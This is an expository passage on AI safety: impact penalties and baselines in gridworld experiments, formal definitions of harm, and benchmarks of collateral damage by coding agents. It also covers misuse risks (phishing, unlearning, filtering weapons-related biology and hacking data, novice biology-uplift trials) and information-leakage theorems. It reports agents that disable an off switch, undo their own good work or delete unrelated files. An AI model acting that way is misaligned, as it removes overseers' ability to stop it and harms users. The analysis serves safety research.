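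Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. An agent had at most 20 moves and usually earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. Causing the side effect lowered its score by 2 points, but the agent never observed this deduction. The researchers generated the auxiliary goals at random, typically 30 at a time, so none of them described the side effect. The full version of the method avoided all five side effects and completed the task except where that required interfering with the off switch.

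Even five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Turner and colleagues explain that seemingly unrelated goals often depend on the same things. For example, almost any goal involving a crate becomes harder if the crate is stuck in a corner.

In 2020 Turner and others tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated environments that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die. Preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single random goal let it complete its task while avoiding many side effects.

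The early gridworld results show that the penalties can work when the designers know a lot about the environment. Both teams gave their agents a perfect model of the grid so the agents could predict what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the β that scored best on each map. That score included avoiding the side effect, so they could choose β this way only because they already knew what the side effect was.

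### Three baselines

One obvious baseline, the starting state, doesn't account for changes that happen even when the agent does nothing. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Once she eats it, the agent cannot return to a state in which the sushi exists. So agents given either penalty with this baseline took the sushi off the belt before she could eat it, which the researchers call interference.

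A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. She would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop her. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. A medical agent with the same incentive might cure a patient and then cause her death, because she would have died if it had never acted.

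The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it also gets the reward. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back on the belt would incur a new penalty. Because the vase would take a few steps to break, the agent has to compare how the future would unfold after acting and after doing nothing.

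Turner and colleagues ran their method with each baseline:

| Side effect | Starting state | Agent never acted | Agent does nothing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Bumping into a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Disabling the off switch | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
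| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

The third baseline did best on these maps, but it has problems elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill the coffee, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task.

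Some offsetting is also desirable. An agent that opens a fridge should close it again, but once the door is open, stepwise inaction gives no penalty for leaving it open.

Neither inaction baseline penalises harm by omission. In the last gridworld in the table, the agent should let the pallet reach the person, because stopping it would get in a worker's way. If the pallet were a runaway trolley, the agent should stop it, even though the map, the movements and the penalty could all be the same. To choose a baseline, the designer has to know which changes already under way people want and, as with reactors and aircraft, whether doing nothing is safe.

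In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the same basic design to language-model agents. They adjust the weight of the penalty as the agent works, and prove that this keeps the average rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target, provided the fallback action is safe and someone can observe the bad outcomes.

Penalties can still make agents less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. With a penalty on favours that harmed this team, the share of harmful favours in situations designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

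### Defining harm by what would have happened

Impact penalties can't distinguish curing a patient from making her ill, because both change the world. Two groups have tried to define harm itself.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a default action, which the analyst chooses. Suppose the agent took action a and the outcome was y. The harm is

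h = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(default, y\*) − U(a, y))

Here y\* is an outcome that the default action might have led to, and the sum runs over all such outcomes. P(y\* | a, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y\*, given what actually happened. U measures how good an action and its outcome are for the person. Only outcomes that would have been better for her add to the harm.

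They illustrate the definition with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so no one could distinguish them by counting deaths in a trial.

The default is no treatment, and survival is worth 1 and death 0. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the patients would have lived without treatment, and treatment 2 kills a fifth of them, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves more patients who would otherwise have died, 40% of all patients compared with 30% for treatment 1, so the survival rates are the same.

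Richens and colleagues proved that this problem affects any agent whose objective depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise. If the person's preferences depend enough on outcomes and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, there is always some change in the environment after which the policy that best meets the agent's objective can be needlessly harmful. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would have been at least as good for her on average and less harmful. This holds even if the designers retrain the agent in the new environment.

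The choice of default can also change whether the same action, with the same outcome, counts as harm. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because by default people don't give each other golf clubs. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so she harms him by keeping them.

Sometimes the analyst must also decide which consequences to include. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the basic formula gives zero harm. To count Alice's theft as harmful, the analyst has to leave out its effect on Eve.

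### Defining harm by what caused the outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for her than the default level.
- Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

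For strict harm, they add a third condition, that the alternative would not really have turned out even worse. The other two conditions don't guarantee this because their definition of "cause" lets the analyst hold some facts fixed at their actual values, including facts that the alternative would have changed.

For example, an autonomous car carrying Bob comes up behind a stationary car and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, but hitting the other car would have injured him more. Hitting the fence has a value of 0.5 for Bob, hitting the car has a value of 0, and escaping uninjured has a value of 1, which is also the default level. The actual outcome is below the default, so it meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because if we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary one, he would have been uninjured had it also not steered into the fence. Steering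 into the fence therefore harmed him. But it did not strictly harm him, because if the car had actually gone straight on, it would have hit the stationary car and he would have ended up with 0.

Bob may object that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If the analyst adds this alternative to the model and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Bob's dispute with the manufacturer is only about what else the car could have done.

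The default level also varies from place to place. Beckers and colleagues argue that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips for income, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition, because the doctor did not depart from it. Richens and colleagues reply that some harmless actions count as harmful under Beckers and colleagues' definition, and that this definition is too hard to compute except in simple models.

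Both definitions need a causal model of the environment, a default and a utility, and nobody can obtain these by inspecting the agent. The causal model describes what would have happened to the patient or the driver, the default depends on duties and customs, and the utility depends on what the person cares about. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), observing an AI's behaviour isn't even enough to determine how harmful the AI itself believes its decisions are.

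### Three treatments in a circle

Trials can't supply the whole causal model either, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave her untreated. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a further problem. They invented three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and ranked the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
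|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore end up with one that leaves most patients worse off than doing nothing.

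Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average outcomes instead. All three options have an average rank of 3.5, so none is better than another by that measure.

Their example counts how many people are worse off but not by how much, and it changes the baseline at each comparison. Richens and colleagues' formula avoids the circular ranking if the analyst uses the same default throughout, because each treatment then gets a single number. But the order of those numbers can still depend on which default the analyst chose.

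### Influence within a system and influence on the world

The tester at the hospital could measure how much the sealed records influenced the ward display by examining only the machine on her bench, because both were part of it. An impact penalty measures how much the machine influences the world, which depends on both the machine and its environment.

If the robot makes the same pushes in a large hall, the box ends up far from any wall and the penalty is zero instead of 0.96, even though the robot's program and movements haven't changed. An agent that always behaves as if it were switched off has no effect in any environment, but it can't carry a box across a room.

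*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which a coding agent completes a harmless task but causes damage along the way, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user sees that the task is done and may not notice the damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts a change as collateral damage if the user did not authorise it. Whether an agent causes such damage depends on the wording of the request and on the state of the accounts and files it is working on. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "the meeting with Sam". The agent can safely do this if the calendar contains only one such meeting, but if there are two, it may cancel the wrong one. The benchmark therefore has to specify for each task which objects the agent may edit, which fields it may change and whether it may notify anyone.

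Even whether an action is reversible depends on the surroundings. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and some classifications depend on backups and recovery commands that the agent's operator has to provide. If an agent deletes a file, the loss may be permanent on one computer but take a minute to repair on another. If it deletes a message it posted publicly, people may still remember what they read.

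## Dangerous knowledge and its downstream uses

Whoever runs an agent can look at the accounts and files it will work on, but a company that lets the public query a language model rarely sees what people do with the answers. If it publishes the model's weights, it doesn't see the questions either. Some users want to defraud or injure others, so companies have tried to build models that nobody can misuse, sometimes by keeping dangerous knowledge out of them.

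### Phishing emails

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised this approach in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. One of their examples was phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to get them to open a harmful link or attachment.

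A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline has moved to 5 p.m. and ask her to confirm on a linked page. A real project manager could send the same text. The criminal's email is harmful because of the linked page, which he builds himself and never shows to the model. If he and the manager type the same request, the model has no basis for helping one and refusing the other. To refuse all phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write emails.

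The same problem arises with disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones. In biology, most of the questions a terrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped a terrorist.

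They therefore recommend putting most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links, where attacks arrive. They also think a company can detect misuse more easily after the model has answered than while it is answering. An investigator can read hundreds of queries from one account and may have evidence of the attack itself, whereas the model has to judge each query as it comes.

They allow exceptions for outputs that are wrong whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children, and for memorised copyrighted text, although its lawfulness can depend on how someone uses it. A ban on such outputs resembles Ammann's rule against conflicting green lights, because it is defined only by what the system puts out. The essay also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented.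 Many companies still make their models refuse all nude images, because users lose much less than they would if the models refused all emails.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. A law teacher commenting on *AI as Normal Technology* objected that regulators require planes and drugs to be safe in ordinary use even though people can misuse them.

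Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Cullen less than you would expect from the titles of their papers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training a model to refuse some requests is useful, but they mainly argue that no such training can guarantee that people won't misuse the model. Cullen mainly argues that changing a model sometimes makes misuse less likely. Both claims can be true, just as a longer yellow light prevents some collisions but doesn't guarantee that none will happen.

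### Deleting a person's record

Machine unlearning means removing information from a model. A woman might want this because a company trained a model on her medical records without her consent, and a government might want it because it fears that a model could help someone build a weapon. Engineers might respond to both by removing documents from the training data and retraining the model. This can fully satisfy the woman's request but not the government's.

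In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people require companies to delete their personal data, with some exceptions. Whether this right extends to models trained on the data is still disputed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a company can't find one person's record in a model's weights and erase it, as it could in a database. But the company can train a new model without the record, an approach researchers often call the "gold standard" of unlearning.

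Training is partly random, for example in the order in which the model receives its data, so the requirement has to compare probabilities. Let D be the training data, z the person's record, and A(D) the model that results from training on D. After the deletion, the company's model M should satisfy

Pr[M ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without z) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible models. In words, M must be as if the company had never used the record. This is an influence bound of zero, and a company that retrains without the record meets it automatically. Using the new model is post-processing, so nothing anyone does with it can depend on the record, unless they also have the record itself or the old model.

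Retraining a large model for every request would be extremely expensive, and the law may set a deadline. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. A company can reduce the cost by planning ahead, for example by training ten smaller models on separate tenths of the data and combining their answers. Deleting a record would then require retraining only one of the ten, and the bound would still be exactly zero.

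Other methods adjust the existing weights and come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model, where "close" can be defined as it is in differential privacy. Some researchers argue that a company that trained its model with differential privacy doesn't need to delete anything. But Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all the methods with proofs were developed for models that sort things into fixed categories, and that these methods don't carry over directly to generative models.

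A model can also reveal things about a person whose record had no influence on it. If a user types in that person's age and address, the model may correctly infer her state of health from what it learned about similar people. It could even produce her deleted phone number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Deletion resolves a complaint that the company used her data without asking, but keeping everyone from finding out about her health requires a limit on association, which Dalenius sought for statistics.

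The company could try to suppress such answers instead, but a filter that blocks her phone number has to store the number. Courts have sometimes accepted suppression in place of deletion. In a 2019 case, the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain links out of search results in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

Someone also has to decide which records are hers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete a woman's photographs should cover family pictures or pictures where she is only in the background. The equation applies to whatever the company counts as z, so it doesn't determine which pictures to include.

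### Removing hazardous knowledge

When a company removes documents about weapons and retrains, those documents have no influence on the new model, just as the woman's record has none. But the company wants to avoid enabling anyone to do harm. If a hazardous fact appears in twelve documents and the company finds and removes only eleven, the new model may still learn the fact from the twelfth.

Finding all twelve might not be enough either. Bogen and colleagues explain that people can piece together a lot of hazardous knowledge from harmless facts, and a model may be able to as well. Removing everything that could contribute would mean removing school chemistry. Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on what the user already knows. A harmless detail may be the one thing he was missing, as the average Lithuanian height was for someone trying to work out Terry Gross's height. Glukhov and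 colleagues proposed limiting how much impermissible information a model gives away, and proved that such a limit makes the model less useful.

Removing documents can still make a model much less knowledgeable about a dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model received all the data. For the others, the researchers filtered out biology related to weapons:

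1. They made a list of terms that are common in such documents. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the data. This cleared more than 90% of the documents cheaply.
2. In the strictest version, they removed all the rest, which was 8.4% of the main dataset and 9.4% of a smaller one that they used at the end of training.
3. In a milder version, a second program read the flagged documents in the smaller dataset and put the harmless ones back, so only about 5% of that dataset was lost.

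Even with the second program, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

To test the models safely, the researchers asked about harmless knowledge that tends to go along with dangerous knowledge. Each question on the standard multiple-choice test had four answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

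Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and this quickly undoes most safeguards that a company adds after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues took models whose training data had been filtered to leave out a subject, and trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about it. These models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after the main training. The researchers warn that this is still not much training in absolute terms, and that someone able to do this much could probably do more. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless dataset and tests used in the study cost other researchers over $200,000 to make.

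The filter didn't help when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary with the question. Circuit breaking, a technique that trains a model to scramble its processing of a subject, made models worse at answering from the summary. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and a prompt that contained the answer.

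O'Brien and colleagues note that a model may not add much if someone has to find the right paper for it, because that person could read the paper themselves. This is more reassuring about experts than about novices, who might need the model to explain the paper.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude without having learned anything specific.

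### Hacking skills in an open model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot used this approach on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

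| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removed material's influence on the score was therefore 9.5 percentage points, and cutting it doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made the released model by giving K3 much more training across hundreds of areas, and coding was among those that improved. Someone who understands software well is better at breaking it, so much of the gain probably came from training unrelated to cyberattacks.

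Moonshot said it made the cuts so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. This requirement is relative to the best open model that already exists. By Moonshot's figures, the released model meets it and the uncut version would not have. But the requirement does not limit how much damage criminals can do with either company's model.

The test score doesn't measure how much damage would result. Companies need the same skill to find flaws in their own software, and the outcome depends partly on whether they find them before criminals do. Narayanan and Kapoor report that security researchers would generally rather everyone had attack tools than only attackers. In 2024 Narayanan, Kapoor and others judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, compared with existing tools. A judgement like that can go out of date quickly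 when one upgrade raises a model's score from 33% to 81%.

### Trials with novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether a model enables people to do something is to give it to some of them and not to others. Researchers call the difference in results "uplift":

uplift = Pr[success with the model] − Pr[success without it]

Like an influence bound, this compares two cases that differ in one input, access to the model. But the output is what a person achieves at a laboratory bench, which also depends on their manual skill, patience and equipment, so nobody can calculate it from the model's answers alone. An early study by OpenAI compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor approved of the comparison but criticized the study for measuring only how well people found information, because making a biological weapon takes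 far more than that.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They were given five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

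The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The most striking difference was in one of these, keeping a culture of human cells alive:

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

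So few people completed the three tasks that the first row is very weak evidence either way. In the second row, a gap this large in favour of AI would appear about 6% of the time by chance alone. The people with AI also finished the cell culture about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, or from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence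 against a very large uplift from the models of that summer, but not against a moderate one.

The results depended on the task. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

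Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. An expert can do both, so the same model could help an expert more. The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which someone working alone would first have to obtain.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written and multiple-choice questions, while 47 had a background in science and programming and did longer coding tasks. Someone can do well on all of these without practical lab skills, such as keeping a dish of cells alive.

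The answer also changes as models improve. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so the participants' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the same trial with these models might find a larger uplift.

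Uplift can change even if the model doesn't. If someone posted a clear video showing beginners how to assemble DNA, more people in the internet group might succeed, and the model's measured uplift could fall. The model would then look safer only because the skill had become easier to learn without it.

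## Which requirements reduce, and why

A new video can change a language model's measured uplift, but nothing outside the ward computer can make its screen depend on the sealed records. Here is what each of the eight cases compares, and what a limit on influence leaves unsolved:

| Case | What varies | What must stay the same, or nearly | Baseline | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure kernel | Contents of one partition | What another partition can read | Different contents | Timing, and what people already know |
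| Published statistics | One person's record | Probabilities of the published tables | Her record left out or replaced | What the findings and her relatives' records reveal about her |
| Passports | Which passport is in which session | Radio messages | A new passport each time | Cameras, and the timing of replies |
| AI agents | An outsider's text | Payments and similar actions | Any other text | Misleading summaries |
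| Copyright | One work in the training data | Probability of each output | A model without access to the work | Copies assembled over many prompts |
| Traffic lights and aircraft | Faults in another partition (aircraft only) | A function's behaviour | Separate computers | Design errors, drivers and weather |
| Impact penalties | Whether the agent acts | The state of the world | The agent does nothing | Harm by omission |
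| Dangerous knowledge | Documents in the training data | The trained model | A model retrained without them | The same facts from other sources |

The traffic lights rely on a rule about outputs, which is another kind of surrogate and compares nothing.

The equivalence below, the argument about absolute requirements, the cap on added harm and the list of conditions are a synthesis of these cases. The theorems on information leakage and discrimination are published results.

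### An exact match between a requirement and a bound

Suppose a customer demands that changing a protected input x never multiply the probability of any event by more than a factor c, whatever environment the system is in. Write P(o | x) for the probability that the system puts out o when the protected input is x and the other inputs are fixed. An environment is a rule that gives the probability Q(e | o) of an event e after each output o, without any other access to x. These two statements are equivalent:

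- In every environment, for every event e and all inputs x and x′, Pr[e | x] ≤ c × Pr[e | x′].
- For every set S of outputs and all inputs x and x′, P(S | x) ≤ c × P(S | x′).

If the system obeys the bound on its outputs, the customer's demand follows by post-processing:

Pr[e | x] = Σ P(o | x) × Q(e | o)

≤ Σ c × P(o | x′) × Q(e | o) = c × Pr[e | x′]

For the converse, take an environment that contains only a loudspeaker, which announces every output. Let e be the event that it announces something in S. Then Pr[e | x] equals P(S | x), so meeting the customer's demand even in this one environment requires the bound.

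Dwork used the post-processing half to show that differential privacy limits consequences. The loudspeaker example shows that no weaker property of the system would be enough. Suppose the customer allows a factor of 1.1, but changing a sealed record makes some screen 1.2 times as likely. A nurse who reads that screen aloud is then enough to break the requirement. To use a looser bound, an engineer has to make the domain assumption that no nurse does this.

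The same argument works for differences in probability. Changing x shifts the probability of every event in every environment by at most d if and only if it shifts the probability of every set of outputs by at most d.

If the environment can reply to the system, o has to stand for the whole exchange, and the bound has to hold for every way the environment could reply. Datta and colleagues proved that a bound that holds for every fixed value of the other inputs also holds in every population. This is because an average of terms that each satisfy the bound also satisfies it.

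*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) cites a similar result that compares two systems. System A never helps an attacker more than system B does, whatever he knows and wants, if and only if someone could produce A's output by post-processing B's. For example, a table of ages in decades never helps him more than a table of exact ages.

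### Why "no harm" does not reduce

Suppose a hospital requires that the probability of harm stay below 1%. No system can meet this requirement in every environment. If the ceiling is about to fall on a patient, for example, Q(harm | o) is 1 for every output o, and harm is just as certain if the computer shows nothing. Any argument that a system meets the requirement must therefore include a domain assumption that rules out such environments.

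Blaming the computer for the ceiling seems unfair. Counting only the harm it adds, compared with leaving it switched off, avoids this and makes the requirement relative, so the equivalence applies. But the resulting requirement is very restrictive. Suppose the computer shows "4 doses due" on 40% of mornings, and a switched-off computer never does. In a ward where somebody has wired a pump to deliver a lethal dose whenever those words appear, turning on the computer raises the probability of a death from 0 to 40%. A system is guaranteed to add no harm in every environment only if it produces the same outputs as the baseline with the same probabilities, which here means always showing a blank screen.

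Real wards don't have pumps like that, but excluding them requires knowledge of the ward.

### A cap on added harm

Limiting a system's total influence at least limits how much harm it can add, no matter how anyone defines harm.

Suppose a program advises doctors, and its advice changes the decision for at most 5% of patients. Assume that it affects patients only through these decisions, and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's health. The remaining patients have the same outcomes they would have had without the program. The share of patients who come to harm can therefore rise by at most 5 percentage points, even if all the advice is terrible.

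However, an advisory program that must change 30% of doctors' decisions to be useful cannot have a cap below 0.3. In the worst case, the doctors were right every time and each change injures somebody. If 20 of 1,000 patients would have come to harm without the program, the cap allows 320 to be harmed with it. A good program might save all 20, but its cap is the same as that of a bad program that changes the same number of decisions. Justifying a lower cap requires finding out whether the changes are improvements, which depends on medicine and on the patients.

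The cap is more useful for a system that rarely needs to act. If a safety monitor overrides an operator in one case in 10,000, it can add harm in at most one case in 10,000. Even this rate may be too high for an aircraft. The limit also holds only if the monitor overrides no more often than that in the environment where it works.

This explains much of the difference between secrecy and harm. The display can do its job without the sealed records, and an agent can usually decide whom to pay without consulting a stranger's email, so limiting the influence of these inputs removes little or no usefulness. To limit harm in the same way, an engineer has to restrict the effects of the whole system, and those effects are why people buy it. Published statistics are in between, because each record can have very little influence on them while all the records together have a lot.

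### The miracle theorem

When some influence is unavoidable, a customer may want to know how much an attacker could gain from it. Researchers who study information leakage have found a single number that is an upper bound on this gain, whatever the attacker already knows or wants. Alvim and colleagues call this result the Miracle Theorem.

Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker gives to each secret x beforehand, and let C(x, y) be the probability that the system puts out y when the secret is x. The attacker chooses an action w and gains g(w, x), which can't be negative. Without the output, his best expected gain is

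V = max over w of Σ p(x) × g(w, x)

If he sees the output before choosing, it becomes

V′ = Σ over y of [max over w of Σ p(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x)]

The theorem states that

V′ ≤ M × V, where M = Σ over y of [max over x of C(x, y)]

We can prove this by replacing each C(x, y) in V′ with the largest value for that output. Because gains are never negative, the replacement cannot lower the total. The largest value does not depend on x, so we can move it outside the inner sum, which leaves M × V.

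As an example, take an embarrassing yes-or-no question in a survey. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully, and if it lands tails, she tosses again and lets the second coin choose her answer. She therefore reports the truth with probability 0.75:

| True answer | Reports "yes" | Reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Largest in the column | 0.75 | 0.75 |

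M is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so nobody can increase his expected gain by more than half by seeing her report. Here are three attackers:

| Attacker's prior belief that the truth is "yes" | What he gains | Without the report | With the report | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 for a correct guess | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1 for a correct guess | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10% | $900 for correctly guessing "yes", $100 for "no" | $90 | $135 | 1.5 |

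The attacker in the middle row gains nothing, because "no" remains the better guess whatever she reports. The blackmailer in the last row has the same beliefs but reaches the cap, because "yes" is worth more to him. Alvim and colleagues proved that for any prior belief that leaves every secret possible, some set of gains reaches the cap. Gains inversely proportional to the probabilities, like the blackmailer's, are sufficient.

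*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) extended the cap to attackers whose gain is any non-negative function of the probability they gave to the right answer. The cap also covers attackers who try to guess something calculated from the secret instead of the secret itself.

The cap applies to the average over all outputs, and a single report can help the attacker by more than that. If the attacker starts with a 1% belief in "yes", a report of "yes" raises it to 2.9%. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) gives the matching limit for the worst single output. That limit is the highest ratio of largest to smallest probability in any output's column, which here is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

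A system that keeps this ratio at or below e^ε has local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data separately. *Explaining ϵ in local differential privacy* (2022) notes that this is stricter than the version for a central database, because it limits the ratio for every pair of inputs. The central version limits it only for databases that differ in one person's record.

Both numbers limit ratios, and a ratio can hide how serious a leak is. Alvim and colleagues describe a program that stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them, along with its owner's name. The leak makes an attacker who wants the whole list 1,024 times as likely to guess it, but his chance is still only 2^−9990. It also makes an attacker who needs only one password, from any user, 1,024 times as likely to succeed, which raises his chance from about 0.1% to 100%. Alvim and colleagues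 therefore also studied the difference between an attacker's gains before and after a leak. Here that difference is negligible for the first attacker and almost 100 percentage points for the second.

### Secrets that the system never reads

The average height of Lithuanian women exposed Terry Gross's height even though the database had no record of her. Limiting the influence of any one person's record doesn't prevent this. According to *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023), ruling out such breaches by association requires limiting how much an attacker's knowledge can change.

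The miracle theorem provides such a limit if x is everything the system reads, not just one record. Alvim and colleagues proved that M then also caps what an attacker can gain about any other secret, however it is related to x. Mestel (2019) proved in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that this cap can't be lowered, because some related secret comes arbitrarily close to it.

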